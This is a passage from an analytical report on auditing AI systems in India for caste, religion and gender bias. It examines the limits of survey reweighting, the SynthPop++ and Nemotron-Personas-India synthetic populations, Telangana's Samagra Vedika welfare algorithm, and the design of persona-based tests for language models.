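In the last case, they also removed 20 percent of the remaining SC, ST and Muslim households, then 20 percent of those that depended on casual work, and finally 30 percent of the least educated quarter.

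The first case, removing half of the poorest households, is the most worrying for an auditor. It lowered the poverty rate by 16 points, but the SC share fell only from 20 to 19 percent and the Muslim share from 12 to 11 percent. The marginals were still nearly right, so correcting them changed little. A close match to census totals is therefore weak evidence that a survey, or a population built from it, contains enough poor people.

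Reweighting worked better for average spending than for the poverty rate. In the fourth case it removed 68 percent of the error in the average, but only 30 percent of the error in the poverty rate. The poverty rate depends on how many households fall below a line, so it depends on the shape of the distribution near that line. The same is true of the rejection rate of a lending model that rejects everyone below some income. Auditors should therefore expect results closer to those for the poverty rate than to those for average spending.

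Because the PLFS lacks the asset data that Sinha Roy and van der Weide had used, Drèze and Somanchi repeated the test on the CPHS itself, with assets included. Reweighting removed from 7 percent of the error in poverty, when they dropped the whole poorest tenth, to 62.5 percent, in the fourth case. The method also did worse as they removed more of the poor, and it was virtually useless when none were left.

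Reweighting repaired nearly all of the damage in one situation, when they removed households at random within groups defined by caste, religion, work and education, without also selecting on spending. This matches the loan example, where fitting to the total number of casual workers restored the correct DI. However, an analyst seldom knows why households are missing.

### The case for reweighting

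In a reply added to their paper in May 2024, Sinha Roy and van der Weide accept the simulations but dispute that they resemble the CPHS. Interviewers can't see what a household spends before interviewing it, so they are unlikely to leave out households on that basis. They are more likely to skip homes that are hard to reach. Drèze and Somanchi themselves suggested in 2021 that the CPHS favours households on the main street.

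In their reply, Sinha Roy and van der Weide tested both explanations on a 2018 government housing survey of 106,838 households, which recorded whether each home opened onto a road. The true poverty rate was 20.5 percent. When they removed households by spending, reweighting eliminated only about 17 to 41 percent of the error, much as in the earlier simulations. When they removed households mainly by road access, the poverty rate fell to between 14.5 and 17.5 percent, and reweighting brought it back to between 19 and 19.8 percent. This eliminated 75 to 79 percent of the error, which they round to about 80.

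This is a good result for reweighting, because road access was not among the matched attributes. Education, household composition and renting a home were closely enough related to road access that matching them made most of the correction. The test still doesn't establish that the CPHS misses people for this reason.

Sinha Roy and van der Weide offer two pieces of evidence that it does. First, they estimate that 36.2 percent of people in the 2018 CPHS live directly on a lit road that vehicles can use, compared with 31.8 percent in the housing survey. But the CPHS doesn't ask about roads, so they predicted access from household size, age, education, religion and caste, which together explain only about 10 percent of the variation. A survey with too many educated households would appear to have too many homes on such roads, whatever the reason for the excess of educated households, so this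 evidence is weak.

Second, they checked whether CPHS households spend more than their characteristics would predict, as would happen if the survey had left out low spenders. They found no such pattern but acknowledge that a null result is not conclusive.

Neither set of simulations covers a middle case, in which interviewers miss people for reasons that are visible but not among the matched attributes. For example, the CPHS excludes homeless people and families who live on construction sites. Such families may well be poorer than others of the same caste and education. If so, giving those others more weight would not fully make up for the missing families.

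The reweighted CPHS still differed from official data in ways that affect estimates based on thresholds. Matching the averages reduced the excess of television owners in 2019 from 24 to 10 percentage points. But the variance of log household spending, which was 27 percent below its level in the 2011–12 official survey before reweighting, was still 19 percent below it afterward. Some of this gap may reflect real change or differences between the two surveys' questions, and Sinha Roy and van der Weide used a further statistical adjustment for it. They concede that matching averages need not correct the rest of a distribution, so poverty estimates can be wrong even when households are missing only because of observed attributes.

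The two sides therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In their talk slides, *Estimating poverty for India after 2011 using private-sector survey data*, Sinha Roy and Van der Weide (2024) sum up their reply as "The mechanism matters". They also note that no reweighting can represent the richest 5 percent if none of them are in the sample, because weights can only multiply households that the survey reached.

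Neither set of simulations reports poverty rates within caste groups, which would be closer to what an audit needs. If interviewers miss poor households more often in one caste than in another, reweighting could make the national poverty rate nearly right but leave the difference in poverty rates between castes wrong.

Repeated audits carry an additional risk because the survey's sample can change between rounds. Adult illiteracy in the CPHS fell from 25 percent in 2015 to 3 percent in 2019, which Drèze and Somanchi attribute largely to the survey missing more disadvantaged people each year. An auditor who rebuilt a synthetic population from such a survey each year could report that a lender was becoming fairer to SC applicants when only the sample had changed.

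Newer official data have not settled the dispute. Data For India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India* explains that the Bank had relied on the CPHS for the years without an official survey. The World Bank's *PIP data update on June 5, 2025* (2025) added new Indian data and adjusted the older series to make them comparable. The Bank now puts poverty at 5.3 percent in 2022–23, down from 27.1 percent in 2011–12, using a higher line of $3.00 a day. The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* lists the 2022–23 figure among a wide range of estimates for that year. The new survey also changed its methods, and it does not show which households the CPHS missed between 2015 and 2019.

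## What existing Indian synthetic populations match and assume

Auditors in India can sometimes use an existing synthetic population instead of building their own. Researchers at Ashoka University publish synthetic populations for whole districts, and NVIDIA publishes synthetic adults from every state. Both teams started from the 2011 census, and neither was trying to measure caste bias. Whether their data suit a particular audit depends on which attributes each team linked and which it drew separately.

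### How SynthPop++ builds a person

Neekhra and colleagues released SynthPop++ in 2023 to generate synthetic populations for BharatSim, an epidemic simulator that Ashoka University and the software company Thoughtworks first developed to model COVID-19 in India. BharatSim moves synthetic people between homes, workplaces and schools and calculates who infects whom, so it mainly needs realistic ages, households and locations.

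The 2023 paper's example covers the two districts of Mumbai, where the census counted 12.4 million people. Only a few hundred IHDS-II records come from Mumbai, so the researchers used records from the whole state of Maharashtra. They weighted these households with IPU until the totals for age, sex, religion, caste and household size matched the census. They then added the other attributes by separate rules, some of which Neekhra and colleagues explain more fully in their 2022 paper.

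| Attribute | Source | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, religion, caste, household size | IHDS-II households from the whole state, weighted to 2011 census totals | One another, as in the state's survey |
| Height, weight, illnesses | CTGAN trained on the state's IHDS-II records | Age and sex |
| Whether an adult stays at home or works | National Sample Survey | Sex |
| Job of a working adult | List of jobs in the state's IHDS-II records | Nothing |
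| Being a student | A rule that covers everyone from about 3 to 17 | Age |
| Location of the home | Map of population density | Nothing about the household |
| Workplace and school | Random choice that favours nearby places | Location of the home and, for workplaces, the job |

Like the census, the file records caste only as SC, ST or neither, so an auditor cannot use it to study OBC applicants.

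IPU copies whole survey households, so the attributes in the first row stay correlated as they are in the survey. If SC households in Maharashtra have more children than other households, so will SC households in the synthetic Mumbai. The file therefore suits an audit of a system that uses only household composition, such as one that sets food entitlements by the number and ages of household members. These correlations are for Maharashtra as a whole, though, not Mumbai specifically.

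None of the other attributes depends on caste or religion, except indirectly through age and sex.

### Jobs drawn from one list

The rule for assigning jobs is the most damaging of these for the small-loan lender. It gives each working adult a job at random, using each job's share in the state's survey. An SC man and a Brahmin man therefore have the same chance of being assigned work as a labourer or a teacher.

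In the first loan example, drawing jobs from a common list would remove the link between caste and casual work, and DI would be 1 instead of 0.75. With millions of synthetic people in the file, the auditor would wrongly report equal treatment with a very small margin of error.

If Muslim women in Mumbai have paid jobs less often than Hindu women, the file will not show that either, because an adult's chance of staying at home in the file depends only on sex.

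The published samples also include people whose jobs are unlikely in a city. BharatSim's *The Synthetic Population*, the project's current data page, includes six records from Pune. Four of the people have jobs. Three are farm labourers, including a 50-year-old woman in the old city centre, and the fourth is a 76-year-old woman who works in construction. Six records are weak evidence, but farm labourers in central Pune are what one would expect from a list that covers the whole state, including its villages.

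An auditor could repair much of this. IPU reweights survey records that already include each person's occupation, and the code is open, so the auditor could keep that occupation instead of drawing a new one. That would restore the link between caste and work found in Maharashtra in 2011–12. Using only urban records, or also fitting to census totals for type of work, would keep most of the farm labourers out of the city. The auditor could likewise carry over education and household income, which are in the survey but missing from the synthetic file.

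### Health, schools and neighbourhoods

The rule for height, weight and illness hides other disparities. Suppose that a fifth of the women in a city are SC, and that 30 percent of SC women are underweight, compared with 20 percent of other women. If the two groups have the same age distribution, about 22 percent of each group would be underweight in the synthetic population. A hospital's triage model that handled underweight patients badly would harm SC women more often than other women, but an audit using the synthetic population would miss this disparity.

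Some individuals' health data also look wrong. Of the ten Mumbai residents in the 2023 paper's sample, three have epilepsy, which affects roughly one in a hundred Indians or fewer. A three-year-old girl in the sample is 65 centimetres tall, about the length of a six-month-old baby. The ten may be unrepresentative, but anyone auditing a health AI system should first compare the file's illness rates with a survey.

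Every child of school age in the file is a student, so it contains no dropouts for testing a system that predicts who will drop out of school. Schools are assigned only by where a child lives, so richer or upper-caste families show no tendency to choose different schools from their neighbours.

Neekhra and colleagues place homes in their synthetic Mumbai by population density alone, so SC and Muslim households make up nearly the same share of every neighbourhood. In real Indian cities, these shares vary between neighbourhoods. Suppose a lender gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes where most residents are Muslim. The synthetic population would have about the citywide share of Muslims in those postcodes, so the audit would find no gap by religion. Neekhra and colleagues list economic variables and a realistic distribution of social groups within cities as future work.

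These omissions do much less harm in epidemic modelling. *BharatSim* (Cherian, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2024) simulated COVID-19 among 3.13 million synthetic residents of Pune. In the simulation, a 15-day lockdown that began when 5 percent of people were infected reduced the share who ever caught the disease from 70 to about 60 percent. The disease model used only the synthetic residents' ages and the locations they visit, not the caste column.

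The risk grows as people find new uses for the file. Ashoka University's *BharatSim* page lists economics, business logistics and urban planning as possible applications. Cherian and colleagues suggest that the program's contact networks could represent groups that mix mostly among themselves because of caste. Anyone who does this with the present population would first have to add the links between caste, work and neighbourhood.

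### Validation scores that leave out caste

Neekhra and colleagues compared the synthetic Mumbai with survey data in two ways. The first was to check one attribute at a time:

| Attribute | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Chi-square | 0.99 |
| Age | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.98 |
| Height | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.91 |
| Weight | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.95 |

The score for sex is a p-value. A high p-value means that the test gave no evidence of a difference, as expected for an attribute that IPU had already fitted to a census total. The other scores are 1 minus the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The 0.91 for height means that the share of people below a given height differs by up to 9 percentage points between the file and the survey.

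The second check was whether synthetic people could replace real ones as training data. The researchers trained models to predict weight from age, sex and height, and height from age, sex and weight. They trained each model once on survey records and once on synthetic people, then tested both versions on survey records. The scores were close. A linear model that predicted weight, for example, scored 0.72 when trained on real people and 0.69 when trained on synthetic ones.

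Cherian and colleagues report the same kind of test, but their table lists that pair of scores for predicting height. The two papers also list two other pairs for different tasks, so at least one of the tables is probably mislabeled. The discrepancy makes little difference to an audit, since all the pairs are close.

More importantly, no test involves caste, religion, jobs or neighbourhoods. Shuffling the caste column at random would leave every score unchanged. According to BharatSim, a survey of its population would give results statistically similar to those from real people. The scores support this for sex, age, height and weight. A survey that asked about both caste and occupation would give very different results.

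### Later versions of the Ashoka data

The current file has 44 columns, including religion and caste but not education or income. In 2023 the published description of the fit included religion and caste, but BharatSim now mentions only age, sex and household size. The project may have just shortened the description. An auditor should still compare the Scheduled Caste share in each district's file with the census before relying on the file.

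Cherian and colleagues also offer a population for 2021. They scaled up the 2011 figures with official projections for each state and assumed that the distributions kept a similar form, so the population has newer totals but still has the social structure of 2011.

### How NVIDIA builds its Indian personas

NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-India in October 2025, mainly to help developers train language models. These models tend to produce the same few characters when asked to invent people, and varied personas make their training data less repetitive. NVIDIA promotes the dataset to Indian developers as a resource for "population-scale sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country builds for itself.

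NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* collection lists 21 million personas for India, which are short texts, seven for each of 3 million records. A million records are in English, a million in Hindi in Devanagari script, and a million in Hindi in Latin letters. *Nemotron Personas (en_IN)*, the documentation for an extended version of the dataset, says that NVIDIA generated the fields in both languages and kept them consistent. This suggests that the three sets describe the same million adults. If so, counting them as 3 million people would overstate an audit's sample size threefold. A million adults across 640 districts is about 1,560 per district.

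Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe how the company builds such personas. A program first draws scores for five personality traits from a bell curve. A graphical model then supplies the demographic record, including age, sex, education, occupation and place. A language model uses the person's name, record and personality to write about their cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. Finally, a language model turns all this into persona texts about subjects such as work, sport and travel.

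Only the demographic record comes from statistics about the Indian population:

| Attribute | Source | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status and education | 2011 census | Age and place, among others |
| Occupation, in 26 broad groups | 2011 census | District, age and sex, but not degree |
| Job title, about 2,900 in all | A language model's help in dividing the 26 groups | The broad group |
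| First and last names | Electoral rolls | State, among others |
| Personality | Random scores | No demographic attribute |
| Cultural background, skills, ambitions | A language model | What the model infers from the rest of the record |

NVIDIA published charts of marital status by age, education by age, and the share of graduates in each state, with rural and urban areas shown separately. These charts are evidence that the file contains some real structure, but they don't cover the links between education and work.

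### Professionals without degrees

NVIDIA states that it assumed occupation to be independent of degree once district, age and sex are known. It gives the limits of the available data and the need to keep the model reasonably simple as its reasons.

Suppose a district has 1,000 women aged 30, of whom 200 are graduates and 50 have professional jobs, and all 50 professionals are graduates. Under NVIDIA's assumption, graduates and non-graduates are equally likely to be professionals, at 5 percent each, so the synthetic file would contain 10 professionals with degrees and 40 without. A recruitment tool that shortlists graduates with professional experience would accept 50 of the real women but only 10 of the synthetic ones.

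In a bias audit, any disadvantage that passes from schooling to work therefore disappears among people of the same district, age and sex. If women in one community rarely finish college, and so rarely become teachers or doctors, the file can include their lack of degrees but not its effect on their jobs.

The job titles are another problem because the census reports only 26 occupation groups, and NVIDIA used a language model to help estimate how common each detailed job is within a group. An auditor who used the file to test a language model for stereotypes about Indian jobs would partly be comparing that model's output with another model's estimates, which may be reasonable but are not measurements.

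The persona texts can also create differences that no survey supports. In the extended version, a language model wrote a text about each person's finances based on details such as their name and occupation. Meyer and Corneil instructed the model to avoid stereotypes. But if it still described people with Muslim names as more cautious savers, a lending chatbot might treat them differently because of those invented habits. The auditor would then have to work out whether the bias came from the chatbot or from the personas.

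### No caste, and no religion in the open version

Neither version of the dataset has a caste field. The extended version includes religion and names, but the open version has no separate field for either. An auditor would have to add caste to either version before calculating an approval rate for SC applicants.

Some information about religion and caste remains in the texts. Meyer and Corneil tell the language model to include the person's name in every description and to suggest cultural heritage through practices and traditions, without ever mentioning it directly. Even in the open version, a reader might therefore guess a persona's religion from a name or a festival, and sometimes caste from a surname.

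Guessing caste from surnames would not make the file suitable for the loan audit. NVIDIA took about 178,000 surnames from electoral rolls and describes their distribution by state, but mentions no link to occupation or schooling. If there is none, a surname common among Dalits will be as frequent among a state's synthetic surgeons as among its labourers. The auditor would again find no caste gap arising from occupation, even if the guesses were accurate.

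IndiPersona, a separate set of personas introduced in *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), does include caste, but it assigns every attribute independently except religion, which depends on caste.

The extended version's religion field needs a similar check. NVIDIA gives the assumption about degrees as one of several and does not list the others. If religion affects jobs only through district, age and sex, Muslims and Hindus in the same district will have nearly the same mix of jobs in the file. An auditor with access to the extended version should ask NVIDIA which census tables connect religion to education and work.

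### An outside check finds too many women in sales

The open version should at least support comparisons between men and women, since NVIDIA drew occupations by sex, but the results of an independent test are discouraging. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) compared seven of NVIDIA's national datasets with official statistics and examined the Korean one in most detail.

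The Korean marginals were very good. The share of people in each province differed from the official figure by an average of 0.06 percentage points, and the balance of the sexes was almost exact. The links between attributes were much less accurate. Bae measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

| Link, in Korea | Personas | Official data |
|---|---|---|
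| Sex and marital status | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Sex and occupation | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Field of degree and occupation | 0.08 | 0.24 |

NVIDIA had disclosed in the Korean documentation that sex, income, education and field of study affect occupation separately, with no interactions. The results show that this matters. In a government survey of Korean graduates, 83 percent of those with education degrees had professional jobs, compared with 40 percent in the personas. The survey covered graduates of four-year universities and was several years older, but those differences can't explain a 43-point gap. The result for sex and occupation is less certain. Bae flagged a link when its strength was below 70 percent of the official value. The link between sex and occupation was at 58 percent with automatic coding of job titles, and at 71 to 73 percent after a manual review.

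For India, Bae compared women's share of each of eight occupation groups in the personas with their share in the PLFS for 2023–24. In four groups, the personas' share was less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the official share. The largest error was in service and sales work, where women's share was 44.1 percentage points too high.

NVIDIA says it modelled this link, so an auditor can't rely on an attribute just because the documentation mentions it. The cause of the mismatch is unclear. The census data were 12 years older than the PLFS, but women's real share of sales work is unlikely to have fallen by nearly 44 points in that time. Bae also had to match NVIDIA's job titles to official groups, which may have introduced mistakes. Bae recommends that local experts repeat the checks for countries other than Korea.

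An error of this size could reverse the result of an audit. If a lender's model favours people in sales, and the file has far too many women in sales, the model will look more favourable to women than it is.

### What developers have used the personas for

Developers have mostly used the personas for work that needs variety more than accurate proportions. Greco and colleagues, in NVIDIA's September 2026 paper, report that ten regional datasets had been downloaded 410,000 times by August. NVIDIA used the American personas in training its own models, for example to simulate users who ask an AI agent to carry out tasks.

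Some developers have also used them as test populations. In Japan, the data company APTO used them to imitate elderly users in a safety test with 100 attack prompts. The share of attacks that worked fell from 6 percent to zero after further safety training. Another project used seven of the regional datasets to test whether a simulated person stays consistent through 50 turns of conversation. Neither test depends on whether the personas' jobs are distributed realistically by sex or religion.

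Greco and colleagues warn that drawing attributes from set distributions does not guarantee a match with a real population. They add that filtering out low-quality records can remove rare or dialect-specific cases. They advise users who need accurate distributions to examine rejected records as well as accepted ones. For an Indian audit, this would mean checking whether the filters reject more records from small language groups or remote districts.

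### Which audits each population can support

| | SynthPop++ and BharatSim | Nemotron-Personas-India |
|---|---|---|
| Made for | Simulating epidemics | Training language models |
| People | Everyone in a district or city | Adults from 640 districts, in 3 million records |
| Caste | SC, ST or neither | None |
| Religion | Yes | Extended version only |
| Education | None | Level and degree |
| Income | None | None |
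| First language | None | Yes |
| Jobs depend on | Nothing, among working adults | District, age and sex |
| Suitable audits | Systems that use the size and ages of a household, compared by caste or religion | Chatbots and other text systems, compared by language, state, age, or rural and urban area |
| Disparities it would hide | Caste and religious gaps that come from work, health, schooling or neighbourhood | All caste gaps, religious gaps in the open version, and gaps that pass from education to work |

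Neither file includes income, so neither can test the small-loan model as it stands. SynthPop++ is the better starting point because it includes caste and the auditor can replace its jobs with the occupations and incomes in the IHDS-II records it draws on. The file's own jobs are not linked to caste, so incomes predicted from them would lack that link too.

Nemotron-Personas-India is more useful for an audit of a government chatbot that answers questions in Hindi and English. The auditor could check whether the chatbot gives worse answers to rural people, older people or speakers of smaller languages. If the three sets of records describe the same adults, the auditor could also ask the chatbot the same person's question in English and in both forms of Hindi, and compare the answers.

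An auditor who wants a population like NVIDIA's that includes caste could build one with SDG-PGMs, the company's open-source tool. The census has separate district tables on work for Scheduled Castes and Tribes. A graphical model that used these tables would contain a measured link between caste and work in each district, which neither existing population has. The new population would still lack incomes and an OBC group.

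## Turning synthetic people into test inputs

A synthetic person is a row in a file, describing, for example, a 42-year-old Scheduled Caste woman who lives in a village and does farm work. Some AI systems accept the row directly. Others need a photograph, a recording or text, which the auditor has to produce from the row or collect from a real person.

The small-loan lender's model is easy to test because the auditor can feed in the rows unchanged once they include an occupation and an income, but Indian welfare systems need much more.

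### Checking who qualifies for food in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for subsidised food, pensions and other benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes how the system combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. When a family applies for a food card, the system checks whether the family meets the scheme's rules. Annual family income must be below 150,000 rupees in rural areas or 200,000 rupees in urban ones. Nobody in the family may own a four-wheeled vehicle, have a regular job or run a business such as a shop. Officials can overrule the system if they give reasons and evidence.

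Before it can apply these rules, the system has to work out which records belong to the same person, a task known as entity resolution. Amnesty International (2024) found from a state presentation that it appears to match people on name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. An auditor would need all of these inputs:

| Input | Best public source | What the source lacks |
|---|---|---|
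| Household income | IHDS-II | Anything after 2012 |
| Four-wheeled vehicle | NFHS-5, from its questions on assets | Income |
| Regular job | PLFS | Income other than earnings |
| Family business | PLFS, from its questions on self-employment | The kind of business, such as a shop or a rice mill |
| Name | Nemotron-Personas-India | Caste, and the different spellings in each database |
| Date of birth | Age in any census-based population | The exact date, and clerks' errors in recording it |
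| Address, phone number, father's name | None | Everything |

There may be further inputs. The News Minute reported that the Supreme Court, when questioning the state about cancelled food cards in April 2022, noted that officials had considered 17 parameters.

An auditor who accepts the assumptions needed to link the surveys can test the published rules with only the first four rows of the table and no access to the software. Suppose 15 percent of poor SC families in a city include someone with a regular but badly paid job, such as a street sweeper, compared with 5 percent of other poor families. The ban on regular jobs would exclude poor SC families three times as often, even if the software made no mistakes.

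### Errors in matching names

The best-documented failures were matching errors. Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, was dying of cancer when the system wrongly matched him to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The state refused the family a food card, and officials trusted the software over her.

Nobody knows how common such errors are. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, and in 2022 the Supreme Court ordered field checks. By July 2022, officials had processed 205,734 requests for review and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5 percent. The Pulitzer Center treats this figure as a minimum for wrongful rejections, but it covers only families who asked for a review, and they were probably more likely than others to have been wrongly rejected. The figure also isn't broken down by caste or religion.

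Amnesty International spent 2023 trying to measure the matching errors with invented records. It planned to submit batches containing different numbers of true duplicates and count how often the software found them. It also wanted to see whether the software wrongly excluded eligible families and whether some groups suffered more than others. Journalists and researchers had learned the structure of the state's data through information requests, which helped Amnesty design realistic records. Amnesty expected no access to Samagra Vedika, so it chose to test EntityMatch, the commercial product the system is based on. Access to EntityMatch was too expensive, and the audit ended without results.

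Unlike in lending, an auditor using invented records here knows the true answer, which is whether two records belong to the same person. The auditor can therefore compare wrongful exclusions between groups. These errors depend on the matching threshold, which sets how similar two records must be to count as a match, so an auditor should test more than one setting.

The results would depend on how realistic the names were. Suppose the software compares each applicant with 500 car owners who live nearby. In a community where many people share a few names, the chance that it mistakes an applicant for a given owner might be 1 in 5,000, so about 9.5 percent of applicants would be wrongly recorded as owning a car. In a community with more varied names, the chance might be 1 in 50,000, and the error rate would be about 1 percent. A synthetic population that drew both communities' names from a single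 list would show equal error rates for the two.

The state may soon hold real data for such an audit. In May 2026 the chief minister told officials to merge Telangana's 2024 caste survey with the planned profile behind a "unified card" for every resident, according to Telangana Today (2026). The government could then compare rejection rates by caste without using synthetic records. In July two civil society groups asked the government to abandon the plan, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026). They argue that the plan has no basis in law and that a profiling system should not contain caste and political data. They also want the state to audit Samagra Vedika and publish how it works. Outside auditors would probably still need synthetic records, because sharing the merged file with them would add to the privacy risk.

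### Faces and voices

Telangana has also used face recognition to verify pensioners. According to The Reporters' Collective, the tool compared pensioners' photographs with voter records from 2019 to 2021. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) includes Uber's facial-recognition lockouts among the Indian systems that need scrutiny.

A synthetic record doesn't include an image of a face. An image generator could make one, but if a face recognition system rejected it, the auditor couldn't tell whether the system or the image was at fault. In a face recognition audit, the synthetic population can only help the auditor decide which real people to recruit.

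Suppose the population shows that SC women over 70 in villages make up 6 percent of pensioners. An auditor who recruited 1,000 pensioners in proportion would include 60 of these women. If the system wrongly rejected 5 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, too wide for a useful comparison with other groups. With 400 such women, the margin would be about 2 points. The auditor should therefore recruit extra people from small groups, then weight each group's error rate by its population share to calculate the overall rate.

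For speech recognition tests, a synthetic population can similarly supply quotas for mother tongue, age, sex and district, because the census counts people by all of these. The census does not record accent, however. Two Telugu speakers from the same district may sound different because of their schooling or community, so the quotas should also cover schooling and community.

### Describing a person to a language model

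To audit a language model, the auditor turns the row into a persona, a written description of the person. The safest way is to insert the attributes into a fixed template, so that two personas differ only where their rows differ. Another way is to have a language model write the description from the attributes. In NVIDIA's Data Designer, which Greco and colleagues describe, the prompt contains placeholders for attributes such as age, and the program fills them in before the model starts writing.

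A template can state caste openly. One template in *LLM GerryMandering* describes people waiting for a ferry and mentions in passing that a traveller's family is Kamma, a landowning caste of southern India. A template can also signal caste indirectly, through a surname. This is closer to many real uses, because people who ask a chatbot for advice on a loan rarely mention their caste, but their name may appear in a form or an email.

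Stating a person's caste and signalling it with a surname measure different things. Suppose a model approves 50 percent of people it classifies as SC and 70 percent of others. An auditor who states caste finds the full gap of 20 points. Another auditor uses two surnames, one with 80 percent SC bearers and the other with 10 percent, and the model classifies people with each name as SC at those same rates. It then approves 54 percent of people with the first surname and 68 percent with the second, a gap of 14 points. This smaller gap shows how the model treats people with those names, but it understates the gap between people whose caste is stated.

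A surname also carries information about region, language and religion. If an auditor compares a Dalit surname from Maharashtra with a Brahmin surname from Tamil Nadu, part of any difference in the model's output may be due to region rather than caste. The auditor should choose surnames from the same state and language, and test several for each caste group. Many Indians have surnames such as Kumar that reveal little about caste, so a test that uses only distinctive surnames exaggerates how often a model could guess caste from a surname.

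How a persona reveals identity may affect stereotyping. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which cues from names sometimes made a model's output less stereotyped. An audit that finds no bias using surnames therefore doesn't show that the model would treat people fairly if they stated their caste.

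### What language models add when they write personas

Letting a language model write the persona is riskier, because the model fills gaps with its own assumptions. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of simulated answers to a personality questionnaire, with no demographic information. They asked each model to imagine the person behind each set and list eight attributes, including gender, race, religion and politics.

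GPT-4o made 99 percent of these people white, 85 percent agnostic, and almost none conservative. Given the same answers, GPT-3.5 made 91 percent of its personas women, while GPT-4o made only 26 percent women. Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and lack of empathy. The share of LGBTQ+ personas rose from 30 to 94 percent with GPT-4o but stayed below 1 percent with GPT-3.5.

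These models date from 2024, and the experiment let them choose every attribute. A population that fixes caste, religion and sex in advance prevents this error, but the model can still invent everything else about the person, such as habits and attitudes.

Kumar and colleagues tested a case closer to that one. They asked six models to write short texts, such as a teacher's lesson plan, in the role of a worker in India. They specified the worker's sex, one of 50 occupations and a high or low score on one of nine personality traits, and requested each text in English and in Hindi. Including versions that left out personality or sex, this produced 23,400 texts. They scored each text by taking its most stereotyped sentence and measuring how much closer it was to typically male language than to typically female language.

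Texts for workers with manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic traits were generally more gender-stereotyped than texts for workers with socially desirable traits, although the pattern varied between models and languages. To check the score, three people compared 100 pairs of texts. They judged the version with a personality to be more stereotyped than the version without one in 66 percent of English pairs and 72 percent of Hindi pairs.

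When persona texts are built on random personality scores, as in Nemotron-Personas-India, the model writing them may express personality differently for men and women, even if both receive the same scores on average. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot reacts to caste or sex should use fixed templates and leave personality out.

### Census-weighted and balanced samples

The auditor also has to decide how many personas of each kind to test. In a census-weighted sample, each kind of person appears in proportion to their share of the population. In a balanced sample, every value of each attribute appears equally often, and the attributes are independent of each other, so a Dalit persona is as likely to be rich as a Brahmin one.

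Suppose a language model screens loan applications and approves these shares (the figures are invented):

| | Approval rate | Share of that caste group in the population |
|---|---|---|
| SC, poor | 40% | 80% |
| SC, better off | 70% | 20% |
| Others, poor | 60% | 50% |
| Others, better off | 70% | 50% |

In a census-weighted sample, the model approves 46 percent of SC applicants and 65 percent of others, a gap of 19 points. In a balanced sample, half of each caste group is poor, so the approval rates are 55 and 65 percent and the gap narrows to 10 points.

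Both figures are correct. The 19-point gap estimates the disparity the model would produce in the actual population, which combines its reaction to caste with the effect of more SC applicants being poor. The 10-point gap isolates the average reaction to caste, but for a population in which caste and poverty are unrelated. An auditor who confuses the two will overstate the model's reaction to caste or understate the harm.

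The balanced sample also shows more clearly that the gap here arises only among poor applicants. A census-weighted sample of 1,000 people would include about 166 SC members, only 33 of them better off. The approval rate for those 33 would have a margin of error of about 16 points. A balanced sample of the same size would have 250 people in each of the four groups, with margins of about 6 points.

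An auditor can run the model on a balanced sample and then weight the results by population shares. For SC applicants, 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 gives the 46 percent. This combines the precision of a balanced sample with the relevance of a representative one, but the weights have to come from a population that represents the link between caste and poverty accurately. Weights from a file that assigned poverty without regard to caste would shrink the 19-point gap to 11 points.

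### The IndiPersona study

*LLM GerryMandering*, which George Rahul, Ronit Jalihal and three co-authors published in November 2026, is the most thorough Indian test with a balanced sample. It examines whether language models treat combinations of identities differently than one would expect from how they treat each identity separately.

Their dataset, IndiPersona, has 10,000 personas with six attributes:

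| Attribute | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 3 | Man, woman, transgender person |
| Age | 5 | Child, senior citizen |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | Heterosexual, queer |
| Class | 6 | Poor working class, ultra rich |
| Religion | 6 | Hindu, Muslim |
| Caste and community | 31 | Brahmin, Yadav, Dalit, SC |

The researchers chose each persona's religion from those in which its caste occurs, then placed the persona in one of 50 everyday scenes.

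The models answered 82 questionnaire items about each person rather than making decisions about them. For example, they rated how far they agreed that the person was the life of the party. Fifty items measured the Big Five personality traits, and the others measured enjoyment of thinking, concern for others, anxiety and depression. The researchers analysed the items separately and also combined them into nine scale scores. They tested 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which they used through its online interface and counted as closed.

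A subgroup in the study is any pair of values from two attributes, such as transgender Muslims or rich Yadavs. There are 971 possible pairs. The researchers excluded the 186 pairs of caste and religion because their design had linked those two attributes. They also excluded 47 pairs of caste and class that had fewer than 50 personas each, which left 738 pairs.

### Two biases that only add up

Audits often report bias against a combination of identities when the model treats the combination worse than either identity alone. The paper uses an example to show why this is a poor test. Compared with a Hindu man, a model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. It rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. Her overall distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²), or 5, which exceeds both 3 and 4. The test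 flags her even though the model has only added the two separate biases together.

This happens often. If u and v are the shifts for the two identities and nothing else is going on, the combination shifts by u + v, and

|u + v|² = |u|² + |v|² + 2u·v

If the two shifts are equally long, the combined shift is longer than either whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. The criterion can also miss a real interaction when the two shifts point in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancel.

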